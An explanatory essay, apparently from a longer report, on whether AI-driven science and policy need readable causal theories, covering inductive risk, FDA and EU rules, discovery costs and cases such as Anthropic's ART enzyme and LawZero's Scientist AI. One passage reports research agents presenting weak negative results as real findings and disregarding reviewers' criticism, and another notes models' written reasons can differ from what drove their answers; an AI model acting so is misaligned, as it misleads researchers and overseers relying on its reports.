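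A flood-prediction network that labels each plot "safe" or "unsafe" also makes a judgement about how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that wrongly forbidding a house costs $50,000 and wrongly allowing one costs $450,000. Forbidding a house is then worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 10%. If wrongly allowing a house costs only $150,000, the threshold rises to 25%. A plot with a 15% chance of flooding is therefore unsafe under the first set of costs but safe under the second, even if everyone agrees on the 15%.

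Good documentation would reveal both judgements without a theory. The police study can list who recorded each driver's race, and the council can get probabilities from the network and set the threshold itself at a public meeting.

### A good predictor that gives bad advice

A government that wants to fix a problem has to know what would happen if it acted, and an accurate prediction may not provide that information. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept many of them alive.

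Here is a version with invented numbers, in which 10% of patients without asthma die:

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, no intensive care) = 25%

The network correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthmatic patients. But if a health ministry told hospitals to give intensive care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, asthmatic patients would no longer receive it and their death rate would rise to 25%. Testing the network on more past patients would not reveal the danger, because almost all the asthmatic patients in the records had received intensive care.

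Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. This helped because doctors already knew why asthmatic patients were surviving. A readable model can still mislead if it captures only associations. One model of hospital readmissions treated a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient was more likely to return. Anyone can read that weight, but a hospital can't use it to decide what to do differently.

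A theory that guides policy therefore has to be causal as well as readable. An experiment can also guide policy. If the ministry tried its policy in a few randomly chosen hospitals, it would discover the extra deaths without any theory of asthma, but only after patients had died.

### How much evidence is enough

Any finding might be wrong, so officials have to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Many of them argue that the amount of evidence people should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. In the simplest case, it is worth accepting a hypothesis with probability p if

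p > a / (a + b)

where a is the cost of accepting it if it is false and b is the cost of rejecting it if it is true. When the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. When wrongly accepting the hypothesis is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and when it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50% and each independent study triples the odds in its favour. Three studies are enough to pass 95%, but it takes seven to pass 99.9%.

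In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Predictor similarly gives probabilities and people set the guardrail's threshold. This keeps the consequences of mistakes out of the Predictor, but it can't remove the judgements people made earlier when they decided what to record. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that even building a model that sorts cases into two classes involves minimising the inductive risk of its intended uses.

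Sullivan applies inductive risk to opaque models. She compares a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles with one whose makers claimed it could identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The two networks had roughly the same training and are about equally opaque. But doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, whereas the supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan calls this gap in the outside evidence "link uncertainty". People have used claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics, so she thinks accepting such a claim requires much stronger evidence than usual.

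Sullivan argues that higher stakes also require a closer look inside the model. Researchers examined the second network with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer, and found that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyles. Its predictions were poor evidence for its makers' theory about facial structure. Saliency maps can also mislead, and Sullivan concludes that when the stakes are high, researchers should use a more reliable method if one exists, even if it takes more resources.

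Her argument is about whether a model can explain something, and she explicitly sets aside whether people should use it. It therefore applies to a council that claims its network shows why a neighbourhood floods, but less clearly to one that only wants a forecast. Even an explanation can rest largely on outside evidence while the network stays opaque.

Inductive risk also doesn't always favour caution. If police stops are biased and a government rejects a finding of bias because it came from an opaque model, the bias continues. A rule that required theories only for findings that call for action would protect existing policies from criticism. An agency should therefore apply the same standard to a model that finds no problem.

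### The case for tested reliability

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations from medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. Trials had shown that these drugs worked, and London thinks careful testing matters more than an explanation when knowledge of the causes is incomplete.

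Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, doctors gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although companies usually have some theory of why each one should work.

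Rejecting an accurate model because it is opaque can also harm people. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease. If an opaque network finds 90% of them and a readable model finds 85%, choosing the readable model leaves another 50 people undiagnosed.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a related argument about computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it usually gives correct results. People can establish that a process is reliable through verification, validation, a record of success and expert judgement, even if they can't follow every step.

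London would allow a model only for the specific tasks on which people have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants tests on several datasets, trials that compare patient outcomes with those under current practice, and regular checks after the model is in use. He argues that the pneumonia network correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question.

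This argument is strong wherever such trials are possible. A government can often try a new screening programme in some towns before others, but it cannot test a sea wall that way. The comparison with drugs also holds only if the decision itself is tested, and many developers report only accuracy on held-out data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions often fail unexpectedly in use.

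Even after a drug succeeds in a trial, knowing its mechanism can help explain its side effects. In 1971, John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, a group of chemicals that cause pain but also protect the stomach lining. This helped explain why aspirin, which had passed its tests as a painkiller, also caused ulcers.

Accurate predictions also help little if people ignore them. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, an opaque system is right 95% of the time, and a readable one 90%. If doctors follow the opaque system in half of cases and the readable one in nine-tenths, they will be right 87.5% of the time with the opaque system and 89% with the readable one. It is uncertain whether readability makes people more likely to follow a system, since people in the apartment-price experiments followed the readable model no more closely than the black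 box.

### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

A doctor's judgement is opaque too, since she may be unable to say what made her suspect an illness, and she may have come up with the reasons she gives afterwards. London argues that this makes opaque models less unusual in medicine than critics suppose, and adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods. It seems unfair for hospitals to accept opaque judgement from people but reject it from a more accurate machine.

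One way to remove the double standard is to evaluate machines much as we evaluate and license clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering this for medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 suggests testing a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirming the results under realistic clinical conditions. The agency might also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

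Officials already have to give reasons for many public decisions. In the United States, a court can overturn an agency's decision if the agency hasn't explained how the facts led to its choice. Requiring the agency to explain a neural network's output would apply the same rule that its staff already follow, so the objection that AI is held to a stricter standard than people is weaker for public decisions.

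An official's reasons are useful even if she thought of them after deciding, because they commit her in later cases. If she refuses one permit because the land is less than two metres above the river, a later applicant whose land is three metres above it can cite that reason to demand a permit. A rationale written for a network's output does not constrain the network's next answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed that a model's written reasons can be far from what determined its answer.

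*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more favourable, arguing that even approximate explanations can improve people's practical understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. For a public body, such explanations work only if the body agrees to be bound by them. A council could publish a simple rule that approximates its network and follow the rule whenever the two disagree, but the readable rule would then determine its decisions.

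### What the FDA asks of drug companies

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The evidence required depends on how much the decision relies on the AI compared with other evidence (model influence) and how bad a wrong decision would be (decision consequence).

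In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model is the only basis for that choice, so its influence is high, as are the consequences of a mistake and the overall risk. In another, an AI system checks how full each vial of an injected drug is. A mistake could be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium.

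For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a description of its inputs, structure and parameters, the reasons for choosing it, and details of its training data. It also asks for test results, with confidence intervals, on data independent of the data used to develop the model. If people will work with the model, the company should test the people and the model together. If the evidence is too weak, the company can add another source of evidence, test more rigorously, or stop using the model for that purpose.

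The FDA acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and in response it asks developers to document how they built and tested the model. A company could therefore satisfy the FDA with a network that nobody understands, even for deciding which patients can go home. The agency's draft guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, where an AI's output only suggests what to test. This exclusion fits Duede's argument about opacity.

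The draft is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left, and that it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart also published joint principles, which Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes as voluntary and based on risk.

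The FDA comes closer to requiring a theory in a separate draft on alternatives to animal tests, such as computer models and human cells on chips. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that the FDA will consider whether a method's physiology and mechanisms correspond to the relevant human biology. A developer can hardly show that correspondence for a network whose mechanism nobody can identify. But the FDA also weighs a method's reliability and its fitness for a particular decision, so it isn't clear that an opaque method would fail.

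### European and US rules on explanations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Developers must also document the systems and show that they are suitably accurate and robust. Anyone harmed by a decision based on such a system's output has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements.

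This is a right to an account of the decision, which may fall well short of a theory of why the prediction is true. It covers only certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The list doesn't include flood maps. It does include some systems that control water supplies, but the Act excludes them from the right to an explanation. The homeowner with the flooded plot and the people below the dam would therefore probably have to rely on other laws.

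The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A Scientist AI in a laboratory could qualify, but it would probably lose the exemption once a ministry used it to run a benefits system. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The right to an explanation applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so it may be delayed too.

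A US executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, covers scientific information that federal agencies expect to have a substantial effect on important policies. Agencies must publish the data and models behind this information, including any source code, unless the law forbids it. They must also state how uncertain the results are and how uncertainty in a model's inputs carries through to its output.

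The order calls for science that is reproducible, peer-reviewed and structured so that hypotheses can fail a test. An opaque network can meet all these conditions, because anyone with its weights can reproduce its predictions and compare them with the results. Critics objected that the order has a political appointee in each agency judge violations, which could let an agency reject inconvenient findings for failing a standard that few studies meet.

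| Rule | Readable theory | Documentation | Validation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI in drug decisions | No | Yes, more for riskier uses | Yes, stricter for riskier uses | Non-binding draft |
| FDA draft on alternatives to animal tests | Partly, through biological relevance | Yes | Yes, though not always formal | Non-binding draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but affected people can ask for an explanation | Yes | Yes | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
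| US order on gold standard science | No | Yes, mostly public | Through reproducibility and peer review | Binds federal agencies |

None of these rules clearly requires a readable theory. Even the chemical-safety principles for structure-activity models, which mention mechanisms directly, call for one only "if possible".

### Who has to be able to read the theory

Creel, whom Duede quotes, argues that scientists, modellers and the citizens a system affects all need transparency. But they need it for different reasons. A theory that only a hydrologist can follow may still help a homeowner who can consult a hydrologist.

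The official who makes the decision needs to know what the theory assumes, what would change its conclusion and where the threshold is, since she has to defend that threshold. But she is a poor choice as the theory's only reader, because people using a model to make a decision can miss visible flaws, as the apartment-price experiments showed, and an agency has little incentive to find fault with its own map.

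Independent experts need to see the most, because they can't find a flaw without the whole theory, the data, and the records of what people deleted or tried along the way. They also have to be free to publish what they find. The FDA's approach doesn't guarantee this, because its own staff review the evidence and much of what companies submit is confidential. The US order would let outsiders examine a model, but if the model is a neural network, they would receive millions of weights without a theory that explains them.

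Members of the public rarely need every equation. London points out that when engineers can explain a bridge's design in causal terms, other people can see which constraints are fixed and which are negotiable. Similarly, a homeowner needs to know why her plot is in the flood zone and which facts would take it out. That explanation has to follow from the theory the experts have examined, or she may use her appeal to dispute something that had no effect on the map. She also needs access to an expert who doesn't work for the council, and many homeowners will find the cost of hiring one a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

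## Whether the split can compete with black-box discovery

A developer can usually leave out a readable theory without breaking the law. If leaving it out also produces results sooner or more cheaply, developers who adopt selective legibility will be at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends mostly on where in the search they have to supply the theories.

### What theories add to the cost of a search

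This cost model uses invented numbers. A black-box discovery pipeline, which searches for results and is judged only by success, screens 1,000 candidates at a cost of 1 each and reports the best 10. Producing and reviewing a theory costs 20.

| Which candidates need a theory | Number of theories | Total cost | Compared with no theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 of the 10 reported results | 3 | 1,060 | 1.06 times |
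| All 10 reported results | 10 | 1,200 | 1.2 times |
| 100 candidates, before anyone tests them | 100 | 3,000 | 3 times |
| Every candidate | 1,000 | 21,000 | 21 times |

If most of the reported results fall in the protected classes, the extra work is still at most 20%. It grows much faster when safety claims come up during the search. For example, a chemist may need to know that a compound won't explode before making it. If 100 candidates raise that question, the total work triples when each needs its own theory, but grows by only 2% when one theory of which structures explode covers them all.

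In Anthropic's search for new enzymes, about 950 AI agents examined more than 200,000 enzymes, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote detailed reports on those 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). If each report cost 20 times as much as examining one enzyme, the reports added only about 0.2% to the cost of the search.

Theories take up a larger share of the total cost as AI systems get better at finding results, even if the cost of each result falls. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which Claude models designed 1,320 small proteins to attach to chosen targets, and 354 of them did. At the prices in the cost model, theories for all 354 would cost 7,080, more than five times as much as the designs. A legibility rule would not require any theories here, because two outside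 companies made the proteins and measured whether they attached.

Sometimes nobody can find a theory, however much the developer spends. Suppose 4 of the 10 reported results need a theory and the developer finds one for only 2 of them. It spends 1,080 and can release 8 results, which comes to 135 each instead of 100. Most of that increase comes from the 2 results it has to withhold or check by experiment.

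### When theories delay the next experiment

The delay from working out theories can matter more than the money it costs. Suppose a round of experiments takes 10 days and builds on the previous round, and working out the theories takes another 5 days. If researchers do this while the next round runs, the pipeline still completes 36 rounds in 360 days, and only the final report is late. If each round has to wait for the theories from the last one, the pipeline completes 24. If each round improves the best result by 5%, the 12 extra rounds make the final result about 1.8 times as good.

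This is a strong reason to apply the rule to results that leave the pipeline, and to delay an experiment only if it could itself do harm. Researchers in slow fields might hardly notice the time spent on theories. Testing protein designs in a laboratory takes weeks, which leaves plenty of time to work on theories. A mathematical search with an automatic checker may have no such waiting time.

A delay between finding a result and releasing it can hurt a team's chances of being first. Suppose two teams are equally likely to find a result on any given day, and the first to release it gets all the credit. One team spends five days on a theory before release. If each team's search takes 100 days on average, that team wins about 48% of the time. If better AI cuts the average to 10 days, it wins about 30%. A review that barely affects a team's chances today could therefore become a serious disadvantage,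 unless AI speeds up the review as well.

### Discovery systems that already write explanations

Few of today's discovery systems are as opaque as the rival assumed in these comparisons, which explains nothing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one of the closest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes algorithms and code, and an automatic test scores each program. The search uses only the score to judge programs, but its output is code that a programmer can read.

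In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The company preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it, and the rule also performed better.

Other systems produce even more explanation. Google's AI co-scientist, also from 2025, writes hypotheses and research proposals, and some of its agents criticise and rank the proposals that other agents write. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts consist of written proofs. According to R&D World, Anthropic's research workbench, Claude Science, includes an agent that checks citations and calculations before returning results.

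The usual competitor is a system that writes a lot of text, but nothing ensures that the text is correct, faithful to the result, or sufficient for how people use it. Selective legibility then takes less work, because much of the writing already exists and the remaining work is checking it. But the rule is also harder to sell, since a customer who receives ten pages of reasons may not see what is missing.

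### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system called ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One of the AI agents noticed the gene for such an enzyme beside a long row of repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

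Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search left readable transcripts, which show the agent examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also linked this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. An ordinary search program looks for features chosen in advance, so it could have missed the pattern.

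But an account of how an agent found an enzyme does not explain what the enzyme does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the enzyme's function is still unknown. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or provide a "mechanistic picture", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. An account of the discovery is enough for a finding that only suggests what to study next, but it would not be enough for a claim that a treatment based on ART was safe.

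The transcripts also don't show who discovered ART. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not yet published their findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

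Mestre's question is about what the model had learned before the session began. Answering it would take an independent examination of the training data, because a transcript records only what an agent did in one session. The dispute also illustrates the race between fast and slow publication. Whatever the reason for the Copenhagen group's delay, Anthropic released its finding first, without knowing what the enzyme does.

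### Papers that the experts rejected

Finding an odd pattern in DNA is only one part of research. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle an entire project. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

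The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also spent less than half of the money budgeted for the model. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

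The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose readable criticism identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, but the agents only added caveats and continued in the same direction. A legible theory helps little unless whoever finds its faults can stop the project or change its course.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. For now, the results suggest that unrestricted systems have a smaller lead in open-ended research than in problems with an automatic test. Anthropic says that most of the recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly quick. Selective legibility requires the fewest theories in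 those areas, so it would slow the fastest-moving research least.

### A formula that others could use

A theory takes less work per result if other researchers can reuse it. In February 2026, OpenAI and physicists at four universities and institutes published a formula for the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely a collision is to have a particular outcome. They had long assumed that amplitudes of this kind were zero in the simplest approximation, but the paper showed that they are not zero when the particles' momenta are arranged in a special way.

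Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how the physicists and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 divided the work. The physicists chose the problem and calculated the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand, but the expressions quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed a single formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 independently derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The formula also agreed with a standard method that builds each amplitude from smaller ones, and with a known theorem about particles of very low energy.

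A network trained on the hand-calculated cases might have predicted the next few, but physicists would have had little reason to trust it for 50 gluons, whereas the proven formula covers any number. The physicists report that the same approach has already produced amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity.

This is encouraging, but it is one case. The graviton work may have depended more on the physicists' method than on the short formula. Anthropic thinks the paper would have been interesting even without the formula, because its main result is that the amplitudes are not zero. The example comes from a field where researchers want formulas anyway, so nobody had to impose a rule.

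### Producing theories in bulk

Theories could also become easier to produce. The Allen Institute for AI released *Theorizer* in January 2026. It reads up to 100 papers on a topic and writes theories about it, taking 15 to 30 minutes per query. Each theory contains one or more laws, the conditions under which each law should hold, and the evidence for it from particular papers. The stated conditions are especially useful for selective legibility because readers can check the range of cases each law is meant to cover.

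Ai2 compared this method with asking the same language model to write theories from memory. Ai2 tested the theories by turning their laws into predictions and looking for later papers that supported or contradicted them. It compared 2,983 laws with 4,554 papers. Precision is how often the predictions held up when a paper tested them, and recall is roughly the share of theories that at least one paper tested.

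| What the model was asked for | Source of the theories | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate theories | Memory | About 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Accurate theories | Papers | About 0.9 | 0.51 |
| New theories | Memory | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| New theories | Papers | 0.61 | 0.16 |

A theory from papers costs almost seven times as much as one from memory. For a rough calculation, let the costs be 7 and 1, and treat precision as the share of tested theories that held up. Among new theories, each one that a later paper tested and supported then cost about 74 from memory and 72 from papers, so the two methods are about equally good value. Among accurate theories, the figures are about 2.5 and 15, so the extra reading is hard to justify.

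This calculation leaves out the time experts spend reviewing the theories. They would waste less time on new theories written from papers, because a smaller share of those turn out to be wrong. But most of the new theories were untested, and an untested theory may still be true.

The results have other limits. A language model judged whether each paper supported a prediction, and journals tend to publish positive results, so the precision figures may be too high. All the theories were about AI research, where many papers are free to read. Ai2 describes the theories as hypotheses and warns that some may be misleading. Both methods produce readable theories, so the sevenfold cost comes from basing a theory on evidence, and the comparison does not measure how either method would do against an opaque predictor.

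### Faults, regulators and buyers

Theories can also save money by exposing faults before anyone acts on them. In the cost model, theories for 10 reported results cost 200. Suppose a faulty instrument has made all 10 look promising, and testing each one further would cost 500. Paying for the theories is then worthwhile if reviewing them has more than a 4% chance of revealing the fault before the 5,000 is spent. Reading the cloud equation did expose its error in dry air, but nobody knows how often reading a theory would reveal a fault in a typical pipeline.

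Regulators and customers could also give developers a reason to supply theories, though developers can't yet count on regulation to reward legibility. Google's choice of a scheduling rule is better evidence of demand, since the company had to run and repair the program itself. Hospitals, insurers and water companies might want legible systems for similar reasons. A buyer who will never have to repair the system, or who can easily blame the supplier when it fails, has less reason to pay extra.

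### What developers gain by skipping the theory

A developer who skips theories can use the most accurate model available for everything. The readable cloud equation had more than three times the squared error of the best network, and a customer comparing forecasts would see that difference at once. But the benefit of a theory may become visible only after a failure, perhaps years later. A company that works entirely in protected areas, such as flood warnings, would be at this disadvantage with most of its products.

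A company could try to avoid the requirement for a readable theory by calling its results "exploratory". Researchers need this category because an opaque prediction is a good reason to run an experiment. But a company could publish a prediction that a drug is harmless and call it a hypothesis, and doctors might rely on it anyway. No regulator has imposed selective legibility in full, so there is no record of how often developers would do this.

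The enzyme announcement shows how quickly people can act on an early result. Anthropic said ART's function was unknown, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards. Anthropic had no legibility rule to evade, and other news may have affected the shares. But investors may not treat a finding as exploratory even if the researchers do.

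Developers can also report a success without disclosing the failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only those accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success. A developer could likewise generate 20 theories for one opaque prediction and submit only the most convincing.

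### Rules that are harder to avoid

The best remedy for relabelling is to classify results by their use. A company that relies on a prediction to set the dose of a drug would need a theory or an independent check, whatever the developer called the prediction. This would also give developers a commercial reason to supply theories, since customers could not use their results for protected purposes without a theory or a check. But customers may have no access to the model, so they would need the developer's help or have to run the experiments themselves.

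Audits could find results that people had used in protected ways without meeting the requirement. If 5% of a developer's exploratory results were in this group, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But auditors would need to know how customers had used each result, and the developer may not know. Contracts could require customers to record any protected use, just as an opaque output should carry a record of its approved use.

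Journals could deal with hidden failures by requiring researchers to register a search before it starts and report how many candidates and theories it produced. Since 2005, leading medical journals have similarly required researchers to register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder to publish only the successful ones. But AI companies can announce results on their own websites, so a journal rule would matter most to developers who want scientific recognition.

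Governments have more influence as buyers. If a water authority requires every bidder to supply a theory with its flood forecasts, no bidder gains by leaving it out. The authority would pay the extra cost, and the bidders would compete to produce good theories cheaply. This is probably the easiest rule to introduce because it needs no new law, but it covers only what public bodies buy. It also can't stop a company in another country from releasing similar forecasts for free.

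### LawZero's resources

All of these rules could apply to existing AI systems, so selective legibility does not depend on the success of Scientist AI. A large company could already add a theory requirement to its own discovery agents. Whether a non-agentic system can compete with those agents is a separate question that depends largely on money.

When Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. According to Wiblin, a full-scale model to match the leading ones would cost billions. Canada and Germany have since put forward money, but not enough to close that gap. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic could go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A valuation that high would let it raise far more than a nonprofit can.

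In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI at scale. The announcement did not give an amount, so how much of the gap the donation fills is unknown.

LawZero might not need to match the large companies to produce useful science. In Anthropic's protein campaign, Claude mostly operated specialised design programs that were already public. One 48-hour session covering many targets could use up to 12,500 hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip, which would cost $37,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. A nonprofit could afford that, although the figure excludes the cost of training Claude. A Scientist AI could use the same public programs if it understood the task well enough to choose among their results.

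### Whether an honest predictor would be good enough

Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more than current systems and might even be more capable, because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin was sceptical, since the AI companies would presumably have invested in the idea if it made their models better. Bengio replied that they did not yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. He has since published the paper, so the companies can now judge the argument. If they still show no interest after a year or two, Wiblin's objection will be stronger, though competition could also explain their lack of interest.

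The safety proof in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It does not establish that the system would be competitive. A system that refused every question might be very safe, but it would discover nothing. The paper states that competitive predictions depend on "separate approximation and semantics premises".

The approximation premise is that training can bring the Predictor close enough to the ideal Bayesian probabilities with a realistic amount of computation. The paper's accuracy guarantees do not specify how much computation that takes. The semantics premise is that statements of fact keep their meaning in subjects where almost all the training data are people's claims. The team expects this to work because one fact can explain many claims more compactly than separate explanations can, and because language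 builds new statements from familiar parts. It describes these as assumptions that researchers still have to validate.

Asking for readable steps may also improve accuracy. The team points out that a Predictor may judge a mathematical conjecture more confidently after considering a proof sketch than from the conjecture alone. If this holds widely, requiring legibility would reduce accuracy in the protected classes less than the cloud equation suggests. An experiment could test this by comparing the system's fast and slow answers on questions with known outcomes.

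Discovery also requires choosing experiments, running programs and responding to failures. Rival systems use agents for this, while the Predictor only returns probabilities. People could do this work instead, but only at human speed. Bengio told Wiblin that the Predictor could be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. That might make discovery much faster, but the July paper's proof doesn't cover the safety of such agents.
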